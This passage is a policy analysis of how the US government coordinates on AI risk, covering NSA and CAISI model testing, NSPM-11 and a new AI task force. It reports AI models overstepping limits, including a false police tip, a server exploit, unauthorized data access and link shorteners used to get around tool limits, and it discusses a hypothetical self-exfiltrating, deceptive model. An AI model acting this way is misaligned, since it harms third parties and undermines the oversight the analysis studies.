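The company can decline to take part at any point. If the tests alarm NSA staff, they can warn the company and help other agencies prepare, but the order gives them no way to delay the release. Trump also specified that no one could use this section to require a licence or permit for new models. The process therefore works only if developers see some benefit in it, such as learning what the NSA found or getting help with security.

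Other parts of the order deal with defence. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators within 30 days. If a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, for example, the clearinghouse should confirm the flaw, decide how urgent it is and help get a fix to the hospitals. CISA was to issue binding directives to civilian agencies within the same 30 days. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said in June that a directive on AI-enabled attacks was coming, according to GovExec.

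The Director of National Intelligence has no role in this work. The NSA belongs to the intelligence community, but Trump gave it these tasks through the secretary of defense (whose department his administration calls the Department of War). The Pentagon's allies in Congress fought to protect that chain of command in 2004.

### What the memorandum gives the Director

The Director has much more to do under the companion directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its main aim is to get the newest AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, none from Commerce, and it replaced President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

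The Director leads one task, making foreign AI a priority for the agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. This fits the Director's existing job well, and nobody else is better placed to find out what Chinese laboratories are building.

The Director shares almost all his other duties with other officials. He, the secretary of defense, and the head of the NSA must write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, including basic security practices for all national security agencies. They must also propose standard methods for testing the AI that those agencies use. They and the Energy Department must help willing companies protect their models from theft and from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. The Director also shares responsibility for speeding up purchases, exchanging data and models between agencies, and designing a training course.

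Most of these tasks were due within 120 days, by the end of October at the latest. During that period the Director's office had three successive heads and was losing staff.

The memorandum also gives the Director some leverage over companies. For the intelligence community's own computer systems, he must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though he can grant exceptions of up to a year. One policy is that no company should be able to switch off or substantially alter an AI system that national security staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Another is that the systems must be reliable and controllable, so the Director could in principle drop a supplier whose models repeatedly fail to meet that standard. This power gives him little leverage over a company that sells nothing to intelligence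 agencies.

If the Director and the secretary of defense disagree about their joint strategy, neither can overrule the other. Trump added that nothing in the memorandum may "impair or otherwise affect" the legal authority of a department or its head. Presidents routinely include this wording in directives, and the executive order contains it too. It protects departments at least as firmly as the non-abrogation clause.

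### Should Commerce or the NSA test the models?

CAISI was already testing models for hacking and biological risks when Trump gave the NSA the deciding role in June. Horizon relayed reports and speculation that more of the testing might move to the NSA. OpenAI and others in the industry argued for keeping the testing in a civilian agency and giving CAISI a more central role.

The main argument for Commerce is that developers have more reason to trust it than the NSA. A developer that submits an unreleased model gives the government access to its most valuable property. Part of the NSA's job is to break into foreign computers, and its director also leads Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. If a test uncovered a new flaw in widely used software, the company would probably want it fixed, while the NSA might want to exploit it. A company with customers abroad may also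 not want to be seen working with an intelligence agency. Commerce's CAISI does not have these conflicts, and it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes standards that outsiders can examine. The NSA's threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is too high or too low.

OpenAI is not neutral, since it is arguing about who should examine its own models. But its view matters more than it would if testing were compulsory, because companies won't voluntarily submit models to a tester they distrust.

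The case for having the NSA test models is that it has the expertise and can keep the tests secret. To judge whether a model could break into a well-defended network, testers need to know how real attackers work and where real networks are weak, and much of that knowledge is classified. If the tests were published, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them. The NSA also employs one of the government's largest groups of people who can do this work.

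That is a good argument for having the NSA test models' hacking abilities, but it does not extend far beyond hacking. Knowing how networks fail is little help in judging whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen. The Energy Department's laboratories are better equipped for that. In mid-2025 Kratsios had suggested that the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies could test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

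The agencies could also share the work, with CAISI dealing with the companies and the NSA running the secret tests. The NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, so the two agencies are less divided than the public argument suggests. Someone would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed about a result. Trump settled that question in the NSA's favour for hacking but left it open for everything else, and Horizon noted that Commerce had become more central again within weeks of the order.

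### The Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Less than a week later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Clayton leads. According to Fortune, Trump told it to coordinate the federal effort on AI and to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

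Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Its power comes from the offices its members already hold. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving the public. He might be able to act against a company that publicly promised audits and never carried them out. Emil Michael is chief technology officer of the Pentagon, a very large buyer of technology, and Scott Kupor runs the federal personnel office, which can help agencies hire people who understand AI. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members. None of the four leaders comes from Commerce or Homeland Security, the departments that contain CAISI and CISA.

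The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to a task force announcement reported by Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counting from the meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

Its members have started three pieces of work:

- They asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".
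- Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about security breaches, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.
- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, were to run a working group on the September accord.

The advisers know the industry well, but several have money at stake in it. As of June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, co-chaired the council, and its members included Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Some of them could lose a lot of money if the council's recommendations slowed AI development.

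The leaders have also sharply warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and Trump has called the accord only "morally binding". *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) found that the task force is concentrating on what it can do under current law. A company that reported an incident late would probably have more to fear from the Federal Trade Commission or a cancelled contract than from the task force.

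Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, was fairly hopeful in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published three days after the announcement. He thinks the industry can regulate itself effectively, but that safety and public trust will also require it to work with the government and others. Gold wrote in mid-October that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington. The task force had held its first official meeting only four days earlier, so those reviews were of his manner and competence.

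### Which powers are Clayton's by law

With the cyber post he took on in November, Clayton has three roles in AI policy, and they rest on very different foundations.

| Role | Where it comes from | What it lets him do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Statute; the Senate confirmed him | Set intelligence priorities; decide the budget request for national intelligence; refuse a department's choice to head the NSA |
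| Acting National Cyber Director | Congress created the office; Trump chose him to fill it temporarily | Advise the president; take part in most steps of the June order |
| Chair of the Super Intelligence Force | The president alone | Call officials together, commission studies and press companies to cooperate |

His legal powers as Director don't match his new job well. He can tell the intelligence agencies to learn more about China's AI laboratories, but the most capable models come from American companies. He can request more money for the NSA to test models if the testing falls under the national intelligence budget, but not for CAISI or CISA, which are outside the intelligence community. He has no general power to make a company hand over a model or report an incident. NSPM-11 adds duties, but Trump or a later president could withdraw them by signing another memorandum.

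The post of National Cyber Director fills part of this gap. The executive order gives the Director of National Intelligence no role, but it gives the National Cyber Director a say in CISA's directives, the Treasury's clearinghouse, the benchmark and the NSA's decisions on covered models. In each case the National Cyber Director only consults or coordinates, so Clayton can learn early what an agency plans and object, but cannot overrule it.

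Holding both posts would also mean that Clayton reviews his own office's work. Under NSPM-11, the Director helps write the joint risk strategy and the testing methods, and the National Cyber Director is one of the officials who review them. If the agencies met their October deadline, the first reviews may have ended before he took the second post, but any revision made while he holds both would raise the same problem.

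### Who is responsible for loss of control?

Suppose a company is testing a new model on its own computers, and the model copies itself to an outside server and hides what it has done. No law or directive described here puts a federal official in charge of the response.

The executive order would apply only if the model were good enough at hacking to pass the NSA's threshold. The benchmark measures what a model can do when asked, and the order does not require anyone to test whether it would hack without being asked. A model that hacks very well and reliably follows instructions would therefore count as a covered frontier model, but a weaker one that deceives its developers would not.

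The order's criminal provisions have a similar limit. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That covers a criminal who sends an AI agent to steal data, but it is much less clear who has committed a crime if an agent breaks in on its own and its developer neither wanted nor expected it to.

NSPM-11 addresses the problem more directly. It requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "steerable" and "controllable", meaning that people can shape its behaviour, monitor what it does and correct it. It also requires them to prioritise research on these qualities. These requirements are a safeguard when a model helps the Air Force plan missions, but they do not apply when a hospital uses the same model, and they do not cover an unreleased model inside a company.

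If a developer discovers that a model it has sold to the Pentagon is not working as it should, it is not supposed to be able to switch the model off without the government's approval. This rule makes military sense, because a supplier should not be able to shut down a weapon in the middle of a battle. But officials would have to understand the fault quickly and act on it themselves. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may contain more detail.

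Other agencies might help with parts of the problem. CAISI could test for deception or unwanted independence under its agreements with developers, though Horizon's only examples of what CAISI tests are hacking and biology. CISA could help if the escaped model attacked a federal network, and the FBI investigates break-ins. Each of these agencies has a reason to act once the model has caused a particular kind of harm, but none is responsible for watching for warning signs across all the companies. In June 2026 a proposed amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) listed "model autonomy" and "strategic deception" among the AI capabilities most important for national security.

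The task force has gone further than either June directive. Its scientific advisers will study "model control", and the government could learn of an escaped model through Michael's reporting system soon after the company noticed. The visa applications were a minor version of the same problem, and the task force's leaders took up the case without being assigned it. They could do that because the incident had been discovered and Trump had asked them to deal with AI. It would be unclear who should handle a less visible failure, or one that happened after the task force had closed.

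## Which lessons carry over to AI risk, and which do not?

The Director's experience is a good guide to getting federal agencies to share what they know about AI models and pay for common work, but a much poorer guide to controlling the models. American companies build them, and the agencies that Clayton coordinates have little legal power over what those companies develop or release. Three proposals in Congress would create that power but give it to the Commerce Department.

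### The Director's levers, one by one

| Lever | Equivalent for an AI coordinator | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Common budget | One request covering AI work at Commerce, the NSA, Energy and Homeland Security | No |
| Appointments | A say in who runs CAISI, CISA and the NSA | Only for the NSA, through Clayton's job as Director |
| Careers | Promotion credit for doing AI work at another agency | Only within the intelligence community, as part of ordinary joint duty |
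| Shared data | One store of test results and incident reports | The task force has begun work on a reporting system |
| Access to the president | The same | Yes, but it depends on Clayton's standing with Trump |

A common budget could make a big difference for little money. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, had 20 to 30 full-time staff and had received only $30 million in total since its founding in 2024, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. It may have received more since. The institute, a think tank that supports Trump's AI policy, wants Congress to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year. The Director can take just under $150 million from a single large intelligence agency in one year, about five times what CAISI had received in total. But he could not simply pass it to CAISI, because money may leave the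 national intelligence budget only for purposes such as shared intelligence systems.

Money moved from the NSA to CAISI would also have to cross departments, budget offices and congressional subcommittees, the same problem that made the FBI so hard to fund. The cyber task force of 2007, which had new money and one combined budget, is a better model. Trump could order a similar effort for AI without a new law, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

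Budget work begins about two years before an agency can spend the money, and AI can change a great deal in that time. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, reports that in March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes, and that two and a half years later GPT-5 could complete tasks that take more than two hours. Models have improved a great deal since. An AI budget would therefore need a reserve that the coordinator could commit during the year, a kind of freedom that Congress has been especially reluctant to give the Director.

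Trump could tell the secretaries of commerce and homeland security to consult Clayton about who runs CAISI and CISA. That might prevent some quarrels between agencies, but many of the people whose decisions most affect a model's safety are employed by its developer.

Joint duty changed behaviour because officers wanted senior rank and could get it only inside the government. People who can test frontier models can advance their careers elsewhere. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers in the industry at over $500,000, while most federal salaries are capped at about $195,000. Experts who join the government may also have to sell their shares in technology companies. Rewarding NSA staff for a year at CAISI would spread knowledge between the two organisations but bring few new experts into government. CAISI is also too small to lend many people in return.

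Scott Kupor, the federal personnel chief and one of the task force's leaders, may have a more useful tool in the U.S. Tech Force. It places cohorts of 1,000 technical fellows in agencies for one or two years. With such short terms, though, agencies would keep losing people who had just learned how the government works.

Sharing data may be the way to coordinate agencies that carries over best to AI risk. Even agencies that resented the National Counterterrorism Center used its database of suspects because they needed it. A database of AI incidents could be similarly useful. For example, CISA might learn from it that the NSA had seen a model exploit a flaw common in hospital software.

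Some of the test results would be secret. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the company sees, and classified details of what a model can do. The terrorist watchlist works similarly. But the NSA's intercepts belonged to the government from the start, whereas an AI company decides what testers may see for each release, under a non-disclosure agreement. If each agency signs its own agreement, it may be unable to share the results with the others.

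Clayton has the president's confidence for now, but his second post is temporary. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies is seeking Senate confirmation as the permanent National Cyber Director. AI companies can also go directly to the president, much as the CIA did when it disagreed with Blair. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis attended a working lunch with Trump and other leaders at the G7 summit in June.

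Access to the president is most useful for settling disagreements inside the government. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune". But the Pentagon's Emil Michael said the company was still designated a supply-chain risk, as Alder (2026) reported in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*. A company that hears different things from two departments can work with the friendlier one. Trump could solve this by telling both departments his policy, but sharing more data would not solve it.

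### The power that no agency has

AI risk and terrorism both come from outside the government, but they differ mainly in what agencies can do once they understand the danger. In January 2000, immigration officers had the legal power to stop Khalid al Mihdhar at the airport, and the FBI had the power to follow him from there, but they lacked the information. If the NSA, CAISI and the Energy Department all agreed that an unreleased American model was too dangerous to sell, they would have the information but would still have to ask the company to delay releasing it in the United States.

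A coordinator can combine powers that agencies already hold, but can't create one that none of them has.

The government can achieve quite a lot just by asking companies to act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Companies have good reasons to go along, since they want government contracts and the president's goodwill. But a company might hold out if it expected Trump or his successor to lose interest.

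The government is also unusually dependent on AI companies for knowledge and equipment. Egan and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear technology, which government laboratories such as Los Alamos led. They put the private sector's share of American computing power at almost 94 percent. The Director can ask the NSA's chief, who works for the same government, what the agency can do, whereas Clayton has to rely on what a developer tells him or lets officials test.

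Some regulators have legal powers over companies but, by law or tradition, act independently of the president. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, warns that a White House office could not regulate directly and would have limited ability to guide such agencies. The Director never faced quite this problem, because every intelligence agency answers to the president. Andrew Ferguson's seat on the task force solves the problem for the Federal Trade Commission as long as he and Trump agree. A coordinator might have to rely on persuasion with other independent regulators.

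### Tracing one case: Claude on real websites

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to think up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026).

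Anthropic made the case public 83 days later, on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company described four kinds of unintended action and considered their real-world impact minimal. Some involved websites run by federal, state or local agencies. The second and third columns below are inferences from the organisations' ordinary duties.

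| What Claude did | Who has the clearest reason to act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The server's owner; the FBI; CISA, if a civilian federal agency owns it | Fix the flaw; investigate a break-in |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | The organisation that runs the website | Discard the form; complain to Anthropic |
| Reached data without the required access token or fee | The data's owner | Close the gap; ask for payment |
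| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool | Probably nobody outside Anthropic | Very little |

The link-shortening cases are the least like an ordinary crime, because no outside organisation had an obvious loss to report. But they bear directly on loss of control, because the model got around a limit on its own tool.

Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting Claude's false tip "unacceptable" and said such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". The same day that Anthropic published its report, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House had responded with a reporting requirement. Congress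 has not enacted a general reporting duty, so enforcement probably depends on contracts and presidential pressure.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A false tip in a spam folder would probably not be serious enough to count as an incident under those laws.

**Who could investigate?** Most of the evidence is in Anthropic's own records, and the company has missed things there before. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, the company found a fourth incident that it had missed.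 It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

CAISI could ask for the October transcripts under its voluntary agreements. The FBI could seek them if it suspected a crime, which is more plausible for commands run on someone else's server than for a shortened link. Neither agency has a general duty to examine all four kinds of action together.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 for hacking ability when the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had its own evidence because it had run the tests, and it published a report in August. But it had deliberately given the model internet access, its standard practice at the time. A government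 tester can be partly responsible for an incident, so another body may need to investigate it.

No federal official seems to have had clear authority to order the most important change, which Anthropic made itself. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. CISA can make civilian federal agencies fix a flaw that Claude exploited, and Philadelphia can make its form harder to misuse. Both steps would protect websites without changing the model. Clayton could threaten to end intelligence contracts with a developer whose models repeatedly proved unreliable, but that would be a drastic response to a tip caught by a spam filter.

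The Philadelphia police could see one strange tip, and visa officials could see the applications that an Anthropic model had submitted. Neither would easily have guessed that the same company was behind both. A coordinator who received every report could notice the connection, warn other agencies within days and put one of them in charge of the investigation. Checking that the agency finishes the investigation would be just as important, as the airliner plot of 2009 showed.

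This help would need no new law if the company reported the incident promptly. It would fail if the company did not notice the incident or decided not to report it.

### A regulator in the Commerce Department

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues describe a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Stronger state laws would survive under all three proposals.

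| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before release | Commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |
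| Other main feature | No binding federal safety standards | Full licensing system | Government standards; possible limits on the pace of development |

The best argument for these bills is that they would supply the missing legal power. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Jacobs made a similar case when she and her co-sponsors published an outline of their bill, saying, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

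The SAFE AI draft would have changed the October case most. Government evaluators would already have been inside Anthropic, and the company would have been liable for unintended actions its model took against others. The draft is also the only one of the three that would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable.

The Director's record suggests that a new AI regulator in Commerce could struggle to get the experts it needs, because it would have authority over companies but not over the NSA or the Energy Department's laboratories, where those experts work. Homeland Security had the same trouble with departments outside its merger, and the Counterterrorism Center did not have enough analysts even though it was formally in charge. The comparison is an inference, because SCSP, the America First Policy Institute and Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss the 2004 reform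 in their proposals for AI.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a similar concern about another blueprint for frontier AI, which would require companies to pass a check before releasing a model. The check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. CAISI has a few dozen people, so it could easily delay releases or approve models without properly checking them.

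A regulator does not need to command the NSA, however, to tell a company to wait. The institute counts only about five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to test the models directly. It thinks this could be faster and more independent than building up a private testing industry. A shortage of testers would delay a model if the law requires approval before release, but might let it through if the government only has the power to block it. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is therefore safer on this point, although companies would press an overworked regulator to approve models quickly.

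Placing government evaluators inside companies could also avoid one weakness of joint duty. An analyst on loan may have to contradict the agency that promotes her, whereas an evaluator would depend on the government for promotion and could criticise the company more freely. She would lose that freedom if she hoped to work for the company later at much higher pay.

Delay is a more serious problem for the SAFE AI draft. The Commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028.

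Negotiations may also weaken any of the three bills. The original FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Anthropic has circulated its own draft to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the Obernolte–Trahan bill and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. AI companies have much the same incentive to shape the law as the Pentagon had in 2004.

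The lead body could also be outside a department. In July Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and a federal regulator supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of using them in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues think this could work if industry did not fund the writing of safety standards and companies guaranteed several years of access to their models, including unreleased ones. The body might be able to pay experts more than the government does. But it would be a valuable target for spies, and the NSA might hesitate to share classified methods with it.

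### More influence for existing offices

Congress could instead strengthen the offices that already work on AI risk. Egan and colleagues, writing for the Center for a New American Security in November 2025, proposed making CAISI the lead agency for AI risk, while the National Security Council and the White House science office would run a working group to bring the other agencies together. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it "interagency levers", such as a quarterly report to senior security officials and a role in shaping what the intelligence agencies collect on foreign AI.

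The working group would probably be the quickest option, because CAISI already has talented staff and agreements with developers, and a president could create the group without waiting for Congress. It would also be easy to adjust as models change. Egan and colleagues would have officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed, so their proposal doesn't depend entirely on companies' goodwill.

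But the levers are mostly ways to inform and persuade. The Director's mission managers had more formal authority than that and still had trouble getting agencies to respond. CAISI would be in a weaker position because it is a small unit several levels below the Commerce secretary and would be trying to lead agencies such as the NSA. Trump's June order, which favoured the NSA, shows how quickly CAISI's role can shrink.

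Supporters could reply that other agencies want CAISI's help. The America First Policy Institute says CAISI increasingly struggles to answer requests from these agencies, including those in the intelligence community. The Director's office had more success when it offered a useful service than when it issued instructions. More staff could therefore increase CAISI's influence even if its formal powers stayed the same.

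That is a good reason to fund CAISI whatever else Congress does. The objection remains that even a popular adviser could not make a developer hand over its records or delay a model.

### Dividing the work by sector

A third approach is to have the people who know an industry regulate how it uses AI. SCSP argues for governing AI "by sector and outcomes", with most attention on uses that could do great good or harm. For example, a bank regulator would set rules for models that approve loans, and a health regulator would do the same for models that help diagnose patients. A central office might help these regulators identify the most important uses and apply consistent standards.

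The advantage of relying on sector regulators is that many already have legal powers, inspectors and experience. They can also judge the same model differently in different settings. For example, a model that occasionally invents facts may be tolerable in a shop's chatbot but not in a hospital.

The obvious danger is a gap between agencies like the one that let Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi enter the country. Each agency would see the part of the problem that affected its own industry and might assume that another was watching the model itself. SCSP lists catching problems that fall between agencies as an advantage of a new standalone agency. Regulators would also each have to build similar expertise, although the people who have it are scarce.

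Some duplication can be useful, as Senators Chambliss and Burr argued after the 2009 airliner plot. For example, a bank regulator might notice a fault in a model that CAISI had missed. The senators also wanted one agency to be ultimately responsible. A sector-based system could achieve this by making a regulator in the Commerce Department responsible for the model and other agencies responsible for its uses.

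The division would still have to cover models that no customer is using. A health regulator can decide whether a hospital may rely on Claude, but it has no obvious reason to ask why Claude used a link-shortening service to get around limits on its own web tool.
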